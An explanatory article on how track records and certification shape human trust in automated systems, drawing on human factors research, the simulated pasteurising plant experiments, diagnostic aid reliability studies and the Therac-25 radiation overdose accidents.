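# How certification and observed performance shape trust in automated systems, from industrial machines to chatbots

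## What calibrated trust is and what certification adds to it

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Automation here means any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, from a ship's autopilot to a chatbot. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the research to the 1980s, when interest in computerised decision aids surged and early studies found that users tended to accept the aids' advice even when it was clearly wrong. Other operators trusted the information from their control systems too little, which also contributed to accidents.

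Trust in an automated system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Users can rarely inspect these systems, so they rely on track records, meaning the successes and failures they have seen or heard about, and on other people's assurances. A certificate is a formal assurance, usually from an outside body, that a product or organisation meets published requirements. Both kinds of evidence can help calibrate trust, but they can also push it too high or too low.

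### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A generally accepted definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that connected research on trust between people with research on trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the autopilot on, leaving it on or taking its advice. Trustworthiness is what the system can actually do, whatever anyone thinks of it. A large part of trustworthiness is reliability, or how often the system performs correctly under stated conditions.

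Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. They drew on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or may have doubts about it but use it anyway because the workload is too heavy to manage without it.

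Later measurements support the separation of trust from dependence. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that recorded both and found only a low correlation across people. When experimenters raised a system's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use of the system. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) put 17 military aviators through four simulated sessions with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general disposition to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each session predicted how much they used the automation. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link, but the result agrees with the review.

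In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways that reliance on automation goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least a day. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers.

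Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers often cause by overlooking how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the healthy cases. Over 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns from this to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly, but will eventually ignore a real one. Parasuraman and Riley used the word "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the people left to run it, which can promote both misuse and disuse.

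### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe the fit between trust and capability, and a ship's navigation system can illustrate all three. The system in this example plots the ship's position from satellite signals, steers along a planned course and sounds an alarm when a component fails.

The officers' trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They over-trust the system if its plotted position is sometimes wrong and they never check it against a landmark, and they under-trust it if the position is almost always right and they still recalculate every one by hand.

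Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the owners fit a cheaper receiver and the share of wrong positions rises from one in a hundred to one in five, officers whose trust barely changes have poor resolution. Their trust can be well calibrated for at most one of the two receivers.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of a system and particular moments. With high functional specificity, the officers judge the parts separately and may trust the steering but not the alarm. With high temporal specificity, their trust follows the system's condition from moment to moment, falling when the satellite signal drops out and recovering when it returns. Officers who lack temporal specificity trust the system according to its average performance on past voyages, even when that average does not apply. The crew of the Royal Majesty seem to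 have done something like this.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose, a scheme with roots in experiments on a simulated pasteurising plant. Performance is what the system does and has done, such as how often the navigation system's plotted positions were right. Process is how it works, including how it calculates a position and what it falls back on when the signal fails. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use, since a system designed for the open sea may be the wrong one for docking.

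Purpose is the part of the scheme that fits machines least well, because machines have no intentions. Lee and See answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, report a stricter view, that people only rely on objects and do not trust them, because nobody feels betrayed when an object fails. They add that users often treat automated systems as if they were human, and that the word "trust" is then appropriate.

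People also infer one basis for trust from another. They take good performance as a sign that a system's inner workings are sound, and they use its known purpose to judge what performance to expect. Trust can be quite stable when it has several bases, but volatile when it has only one.

A track record is evidence about a system's performance, and people can only infer its process and purpose from that record. The record also covers only the conditions in which it was built up. A thousand voyages with a good signal don't show what happens without one. Certification can supply evidence about performance, process or purpose. An examiner can measure the system's accuracy in trials, review its design, or specify the uses for which the approval holds. The officer on the bridge sees none of this work, so how useful the certificate is to them depends on whether they know what it covers and trust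 the institution that issued it.

Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. This institutional trust takes little effort, and users can place it in an automated system they have never used.

An assurance can also be wrong without the user noticing. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms had occurred, but gossip that understated how often false alarms happened counteracted this effect. The false assurance changed people's behaviour despite their own experience. Trust in a category is also fragile because it rests on rules that describe normal operation. It may collapse when conditions become abnormal and the assurance no longer applies.

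### Standards, certificates and who checks whom

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a common vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines its basic term, "specified requirement", as a need or expectation that someone has stated. A standard is a published document that sets out such requirements, in detail or in general terms, so that others can check a product, process, organisation or person against them.

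In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information about what is being assessed and objectively evaluates how far it meets the requirements. The requirements have to exist before the audit begins, since otherwise the auditor would not know what information to gather.

Verification and validation both require objective evidence. Verification confirms that a claim is true, and it suits claims about past events or existing results, such as the claim that a navigation system plotted the right position in 98% of last year's trials. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a particular intended use, such as the claim that the same system will work on a coastal ferry. Validation therefore involves a prediction, and a system whose past results have been verified may still be unsuitable for a new job.

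Certification is a statement that the requirements have been met, issued by a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. When the maker issues the statement itself, it is a declaration. If the maker hires a consultant but controls the consultant's work, the ISO/IEC vocabulary still classes the activity as first-party. Checks by a purchaser, or by a regulator that protects consumers, are second-party. Everyday usage is looser. For example, an aviation regulator's approval of an aircraft is also called a certificate.

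A certifier checks a maker or its product, and an accreditation body checks the certifier, attesting that it is competent and impartial in a given kind of assessment. Accreditation bodies draw their authority from governments, contracts or acceptance in the market, and may assess one another as peers. The checking stops somewhere along this chain, and the public then has to take an institution on trust. The international arrangements for accreditation also change. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of accreditation bodies, ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and its website now refers readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

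The scope of a certificate matters as much as the name on it. According to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), people most often associate certification with ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management. Those standards concern how an organisation runs itself, so a manufacturer of navigation systems could hold both certificates and still sell an inaccurate receiver. ISO/IEC's vocabulary also states that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

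### How researchers measure calibration

A study of calibration has to measure people's trust, establish what the system can do, and compare the two. Wischnewski and colleagues found 96 papers that did this, none of which reported a field study. They left out experiments that showed only that an explanation had raised trust, because that result does not show whether the system deserved the extra trust.

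Trust ratings are hard to compare with a system's reliability because a score of five out of seven has no equivalent in percentage points. Researchers therefore often check only whether people rate a reliable system above an unreliable one, which is closer to a test of resolution than of calibration. The questionnaires also do not agree well with each other. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* found two of them only weakly related. Even when ratings become better calibrated, behaviour may not change. In a 1994 experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

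Many researchers therefore count decisions. The over-reliance rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that a user follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right outputs that the user rejects. Comparing how often people follow the system with how often it is right cannot replace these measures, because the two frequencies can match even when people follow wrong outputs and reject right ones.

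Take a task with two possible answers and an aid that is right 80% of the time. A user who always follows the aid scores 80%. Another user follows it 80% of the time, choosing at random when to do so, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. This user is correct when following a right output (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and when rejecting a wrong one (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which makes 68%. Over 100 decisions the expected counts are these:

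| | Aid right (80) | Aid wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User follows the aid | 64 correct answers | 16 errors (over-reliance) |
| User rejects the aid | 16 errors (under-reliance) | 4 correct answers |

If an aid is right 80% of the time and a user follows it at random 80% of the time, the user's rate of reliance matches the aid's reliability, but the user scores 68%, 12 points worse than someone who always follows it. In general, a user who follows an aid of reliability *p* at random with frequency *q* scores *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This rises with *q* whenever *p* is above one half, so a user who cannot tell good outputs from bad should follow the aid every time. A user who can tell them apart perfectly also follows the aid in 80 cases out of 100, but scores 100%. Another user with the same rate of reliance, who rejects 20 right outputs and accepts all 20 wrong ones, scores 60%.

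Similarly, real users working with an automated aid are often less accurate than the aid alone, because they misjudge which of its recommendations are correct (Patton, 2023, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*).

People whose decisions match an aid's advice may not have relied on it, because they might have given the same answer without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 had people answer first, see the advice and then decide whether to revise. This design lets researchers focus on cases where the first answer and the advice differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer despite incorrect advice. Ideally both scores equal 1. The evidence is narrow,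 however, because 20 of the 22 experiments in the review tested novices rather than people with expertise in the task.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each output turned out right, because a person who follows an aid that was very likely to be correct has decided well even if the aid turns out to be wrong. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, and the appropriate level as that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. They divide the shortfall from the best attainable score into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

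The information available determines which component explains the 68%. If nothing distinguishes the aid's good outputs from its bad ones, the best possible score is 80%, and the user loses 12 points by following the aid too rarely. If cues mark every bad output, the user could have scored 100% at the same rate of reliance, so the whole 32-point gap is discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues applied this analysis to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, as the original researchers had suspected, but correcting the rate would have gained them little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, participants who were told the AI's accuracy did better than those shown a heatmap explanation of its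 predictions, and had a smaller discrimination loss. This result is encouraging because a performance certificate could provide a similar accuracy figure. However, it comes with a large reservation, because the AI was so much better than the participants at this task that following it every time would have beaten both groups.

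## The simulated pasteurising plant: how trust follows a machine's faults

The distinction between performance, process and purpose grew out of experiments in which volunteers operated a simulated milk pasteurising plant. The human factors researchers Muir and Moray ran the earliest experiments but did not publish the results until 1996, after Lee and Moray had published papers on later ones in 1992 and 1994. The experimenters decided when the machine would fail and asked for a trust rating after each run, so they could compare its faults with the volunteers' trust over time.

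### Running the plant

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulation and described how it works. Raw milk enters a main vat, a pump sends it to a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat to be heated again. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, which would shut the plant down.

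In manual mode the operator types in a target flow rate for the pump, while in automatic mode the system adjusts the rate to match the incoming milk. The screen shows a score, which is the share of the milk leaving the main vat that the plant has successfully pasteurised. Jieun Lee's version automated only the pump. Lee and Moray's had two pumps and a heater, each of which operators could set to manual or automatic.

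### How trust fell and recovered

In the 1992 experiment, as Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe it in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Faults began on trials 26 and 40, when a pump stopped responding accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the thesis behind the published papers, John Lee (1992) reported that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's account, trust could recover even while a fault continued, but it did not return to its earlier level.

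Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give its coefficients, which multiply out to:

trust(*t*) = 0.570 × trust(*t* − 1) − 0.740 × fault(*t*) + 0.296 × fault(*t* − 1) + 0.062 × performance(*t*) − 0.013 × performance(*t* − 1)

Here *t* is the current trial and *t* − 1 the one before. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is the output of operator and automation together, as a percentage of the best possible. Fault is a code for how far the pump deviated from its setting: 0 for no fault, 1 for an average error of 15%, 2 for 20%, 3 for 30%, and 4 for 35%.

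The first term makes trust change gradually, since 57% of the previous level carries over to the next trial. The positive coefficient on the previous trial's fault offsets part of the loss that would otherwise carry over. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding data from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. Older trials still affect trust, but only through the level carried over from the previous trial.

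For example, if performance stays at 80 and nothing fails, trust settles at 9.1. The table gives the equation's values when a fault of the largest size then occurs.

| Trial | One-trial fault, performance stays at 80 | One-trial fault, performance dips to 60 | Continuing fault, performance stays at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First trial with the fault | 6.2 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
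| One trial later | 8.6 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Two trials later | 8.8 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Three trials later | 8.9 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Eventually | 9.1 | 9.1 | 5.0 |

A brief fault lowers trust by three or four points, most of which return on the next good trial. If a fault continues and performance stays the same, trust falls towards 5. In this equation, trust can recover while the fault continues only if performance improves, for instance because the operator has learned to work around the pump.

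The equation describes trust under the conditions Lee and Moray tested. Raeth and Reising objected that those conditions covered too narrow a range of faults and performance for the equation to be used in a cockpit. Outside that range, it can give impossible values. For example, if performance were perfect on every trial, it would give a trust rating of 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10.

Another simplification is that a ten-point rise in performance adds as much trust as a ten-point fall removes. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 participants completed 40 trials each. In each trial, they picked out a picture they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether that answer was correct. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Its failures changed trust more than its successes did. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy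 Interactions* (2025) proposes a model that switches between several linear equations, which allows trust to fall faster than it rises.

People can lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success without being biased. Someone who has seen an aid succeed nine times out of ten would estimate its reliability at 90%. Another success raises that estimate to 10 out of 11, or 91%, whereas a failure lowers it to 9 out of 11, or 82%. Yang and colleagues also found that participants lost more trust after the aid's mistakes when their own final answer was wrong than when they got it right anyway. This effect is harder to defend, because the aid had failed in both cases.

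### Trust and self-confidence

An operator who distrusts the automatic pump has to run it by hand, so the choice between automatic and manual control also depends on the operator's confidence in their own skill. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the pump at 7, but one rates their own skill at 9 and the other at 4. The first has a reason to take over, and the second to leave the automatic mode on. Lee and Moray therefore related the use of automation to trust minus self-confidence. The role of self-confidence may help explain the low correlation between trust and use that Patton and Wickens found in their review.

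In his thesis, John Lee tested the idea with a time-series model, which follows the same quantities from one trial to the next. Trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's individual bias, explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the plant's three controllers. Since these percentages include the biases, they overstate what trust and self-confidence explain alone. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the individual biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

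Jieun Lee's later data show the same pattern, but less strongly. Ten engineering students each ran nine versions of the plant, which gave 90 pairs of ratings. When trust exceeded self-confidence, the students used the automatic pump 31% of the time and made 19 manual adjustments on average. When self-confidence exceeded trust, they used the pump 25% of the time and made 45 adjustments on average.

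*The dynamics of trust*, which also used simulated process control, compared automation with human partners. Trust was related to the handing over of tasks in the same way for both, but less strongly with human partners.

If people decide by comparing their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves, calibrated trust is not enough for good decisions. An operator who judges the automatic pump correctly but overrates their own skill will still switch to manual control when the pump would have done better.

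### Which faults operators react to

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found a high positive correlation between trust and use. Operators used automation when they trusted it and took manual control when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less as their trust increased, and John Lee found that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. Less monitoring frees attention for other work, but it makes operators less likely to notice faults that should lower their trust.

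Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components or other systems. In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust was functionally specific between components but less so within them.

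Muir and Moray varied both the pump and its display. The pump could deliver exactly the requested flow, a flow with a constant error, or one with a random error. The display could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways. Trust was highest with no error, lower with a constant error and lowest with a random one. A constant error is easier to compensate for, because an operator who knows that the pump always delivers 10% too much can ask for less.

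Jieun Lee's replications raise doubts about how well such trust matches capability. In the experiment with engineering students, a constant pump error lost milk and lowered the average score from about 90 to 84, but pump errors had no significant effect on overall trust. Random display errors did reduce overall trust. They also lowered trust in the pump's control from 81 to 69 on a 100-point scale, although the display did not directly affect the flow.

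### Whether trust begins with faith

Muir had expected trust in a new machine to develop like trust between people. It would depend first on predictability, meaning that the machine acts consistently, then on dependability, meaning that the operator can count on the machine as a whole, and finally on faith that it will cope with situations the operator has not yet seen. Muir and Moray asked operators to rate all three and tested which rating best predicted overall trust at different stages. They found the reverse order, in which faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability and finally predictability.

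Researchers have cited this result widely, but later experiments have not reproduced it. In Jieun Lee's first replication, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. The journal version appeared in 2021, and FORRT, an open-research project, lists it as a failed replication in its replication atlas. In the experiment with engineering students, dependability was again the best predictor at first, but faith was the best predictor at the end of training.

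Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, reported two more experiments with the pasteuriser, one with engineering students like those in the original. In both, dependability was the best predictor of trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. Trust did not start with faith in any of the replications, but they differed in what came next.

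The evidence for any fixed sequence is weak. The original experiment had six participants, and Jieun Lee's two analyses used nine and ten. At some stages of the first replication, ratings of predictability and dependability also overlapped too much to separate cleanly with statistics. The questionnaire's wording may also have favoured dependability, because operators rated how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to rating how far they trusted it.

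Muir and Moray's operators also used automation less, running the pump automatically only 12% of the time, compared with 64% and 27% in the two replications. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, but also mentions cultural differences and missing details of the original simulation.

### How reliable a diagnostic aid has to be

The pasteuriser's controllers act on the plant directly, whereas a diagnostic aid, such as an alarm, only reports whether something is wrong and leaves the response to the user. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined 35 data points from 20 studies to see how reliable such an aid must be before it helps. People performed better with the aid than without it when its reliability was above about 70%, but below that level it could make them perform worse.

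A poor aid does harm because people keep using it. If they ignored it, they would lose little. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold for a useful aid at around 75% reliability and noted that people may continue to depend on a less reliable one even when they would do better without its advice.

The threshold is an average across tasks, and each user's break-even point depends on how well they do alone. Someone who is right 60% of the time gains by following an aid that is right 65% of the time, but someone who is right 90% of the time loses by always deferring to an aid that is right 80% of the time.

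The kind of error matters too. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a task like flying while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alert made 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts among 80 aircraft, and in another it made 16 false alarms and missed 4. Although both alerts were right 75% of the time, the pilots responded less readily to the one with more false alarms. But with it they detected conflicts more accurately and performed the flying task better.

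People can learn how far to rely on an aid's alarms and on its silence. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined earlier studies and found that users followed alarms more often when alarms were more likely to be right, and relied on silence more often when silence was more likely to mean all was well. They also checked for themselves more often when the aid performed worse.

In Schuler's own experiments, participants used feedback from each trial to adjust separately to alarms and silences. Those who were told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted slightly faster. A certificate that stated this likelihood might therefore speed up learning, but most of the adjustment here came from experience.

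### Noticing a silent decline

A system can also become less reliable without an alarm or an obvious breakdown. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed how much reliability an aid has to lose before people notice. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially right 75% or 90% of the time. After at least 60 training trials, they completed 100 more, in which the aid's reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. They checked each output and pressed a button when they thought the aid had got worse.

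The table shows the estimated loss, in percentage points, at which half the participants would have reported a failure.

| Trials completed | Aid initially 75% reliable | Aid initially 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The figures for 20 trials are extrapolations, because the experiment included no loss above 10 points. The difference between the two aids is statistically clear only at 80 and 100 trials. By then, people who had started with the better aid needed to see a larger decline before they reported it. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads users to dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

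Some of the delay is unavoidable. If an aid's reliability drops from 90% to 85%, the expected number of errors in 20 trials rises only from two to three, and an aid that is still 90% reliable will make three or more errors about a third of the time. Over 100 trials, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 15, and an unchanged aid would make 15 or more only about 7% of the time.

The lower threshold for the 75% aid also led to more false alarms. According to the fitted model, a typical participant using that aid had a 31% chance of reporting a failure within 100 trials when nothing had changed, compared with 9% for the better aid. With a real loss of five points, the chances were 68% and 55%. Users of the better aid missed more real declines, but their caution was not simply complacency, because it also prevented many false alarms.

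Trust can also lag behind when a system improves. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people use an aid to identify the dominant colour in an image, and varied the aid's reliability over 300 trials. Trust did not recover easily once people had used the aid at low reliability.

### What made learning possible

The pasteuriser's operators had unusually good conditions for learning how well it worked. They repeated the same task dozens of times, so they could easily notice a fault after a run of normal trials and see whether the pump worked again afterwards. A score on the screen showed how well the plant was doing. They also knew the task. In Jieun Lee's first replication, students trained for at least eight sessions and had to keep their scores above 80% before the experiment began. Someone who asks a chatbot a question they cannot answer themselves often has none of these advantages.

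Even in the plant, people who noticed errors could not always identify the source. Nine of the twelve students in that replication told Jieun Lee that they had noticed errors, but they could not explain how the pump's errors differed from the display's.

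## The Therac-25: what a record without failures proves

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the machine, and hospitals had installed eleven. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died from their overdoses. A patient in Yakima, Washington, who already had terminal cancer, died from complications related to the overdose. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the case from lawsuits and regulators' files, but had to infer much about how AECL developed the software.

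A score on the screen showed the pasteuriser's operators how each run had gone. Radiotherapy staff had no such feedback, because the full extent of a radiation burn can take days or weeks to appear. They had to judge the machine by treatments that seemed to go well and by what the manufacturer told them.

### How the overdoses happened

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a beam. For shallow tumours, it treated the patient directly with the electrons, after magnets had spread the beam to a safe intensity. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a filter that evened them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path, so the patient was in danger if the strong beam came on with the turntable in the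 wrong position.

Machines of this type traditionally had electromechanical interlocks, which keep the beam off unless the equipment is in place. The Therac-25 replaced many of them with software that a single programmer had developed over several years.

The two accidents in Tyler, in March and April 1986, came from a fault in the way the software handled corrections:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, since most treatments used X-rays, and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software registered that data entry was complete.
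2. One routine read the entry and loaded the settings for an X-ray beam. It then began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the command line.
4. The software had a check for such edits, but it worked only while a certain flag was on. A timing subroutine, which ran several times while the magnets moved, switched the flag off at the end of its first run. The software therefore missed any later edit.
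5. Another routine, which controlled the turntable, did read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. Nothing compared the turntable's position with the beam settings, and the screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready".

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of routines that run at the same time. The patient in March received a concentrated electron beam at the X-ray current. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The beam also overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202. This looked like an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

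The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 had a different cause. While the operator prepared a treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times and added 1 to a counter on each pass. The software checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments, and the full beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

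### Why the same code had hurt nobody before

AECL had reused some electron-mode routines from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, whose software contained the fault that caused the Tyler accidents. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on the Therac-20 there whenever a new class of students started using it. This could happen three times a week and then not again for months. After the Tyler accidents, Borger experimented with the console and found that certain sequences of corrections, of the kind beginners made, blew the fuses.

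The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam off when the software made this error, so its record of no injuries depended on both the software and the circuits. AECL reused the code in the Therac-25 without duplicating all the circuits. As Leveson and Turner put it, safety is a quality of the system in which software runs and not of the software itself. The Therac-20's record also included failures. Its blown fuses were evidence of the fault, but nobody connected them with the software until patients had died on the Therac-25.

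### How the clinics came to trust the machine

The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before the first accident there. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her training had led her to believe the machine's many safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible.

The machine's frequent error messages did not shake this trust either. Many consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most messages had nothing to do with patient safety, and after a "treatment pause" the operator could resume up to five times by pressing a single key. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose", and the operator pressed the key four times. An AECL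 technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

These warnings resembled the false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley blamed for much disuse of automation, but staff dismissed them and kept using the machine. Staff had learned from experience that a pause meant inconvenience, and they couldn't tell from the messages whether a pause was harmless or dangerous. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

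The manufacturer's assurances also discouraged staff from investigating. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch, redesigned the mechanism and told hospitals that the machine was now safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, AECL wrote that no malfunction could have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later said that the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had claimed the machine was so much safer. After the March accident in Tyler, AECL's engineers again ruled out an overdose and suggested an electrical fault. An outside firm found no such fault, the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the next overdose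 happened on 11 April.

AECL's confidence rested partly on a fault tree it drew up in 1983, a diagram used to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it and calculate their probabilities. The company left out programming errors because, it said, extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to the event "computer selects wrong energy" without justifying the figure. A new safety analysis after the accidents included software, but it used one generic failure rate for every kind of software error and justified that rate by the Therac-25's own past performance.

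The FDA's clearance added little independent evidence. To get clearance for such a machine, a manufacturer only had to show that it was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. The clearance therefore also depended on the record of other machines.

### What 500 uneventful patients prove

Suppose that each treatment carries the same probability *p* of an overdose, independently of the others. The probability of *n* treatments without an overdose is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how large *p* could be without making such a clean record very surprising, set this probability to 5%:

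(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. If *p* were any higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

For Tyler's 500 patients, the upper bound is 3/500, or one overdose in 167 patients. If each patient had 30 sessions, the bound for the 15,000 sessions is lower, at one overdose in 5,000. But at that rate, a clinic giving 30 treatments every working day would average one overdose about every eight months. Two years without an overdose were therefore compatible with a machine that no hospital would knowingly have used.

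Even this weak conclusion depends on assumptions that did not hold, such as a constant probability of an overdose. That probability rose as the operator in Tyler gained experience and typed faster, because the fault appeared only when someone made a correction within eight seconds. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce it. Sessions with slower typing had hardly tested the software for this fault.

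The rule also depends on someone noticing every failure. Staff in Yakima attributed their first patient's burn to "cause unknown", and no one carefully investigated the overdose in Marietta, Georgia, the earliest of the six. US rules at the time required manufacturers but not hospitals to report injuries, and clinics learned of each other's accidents mostly by word of mouth. A clinic that had seen no overdoses therefore could not infer that there had been none elsewhere.

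### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of treatments. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

The target comes from civil aviation, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defended it as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they concluded that, before a system entered service, nobody could show that complex software met the target.

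Their argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. If the observer starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. For even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer must already have seen a billion.

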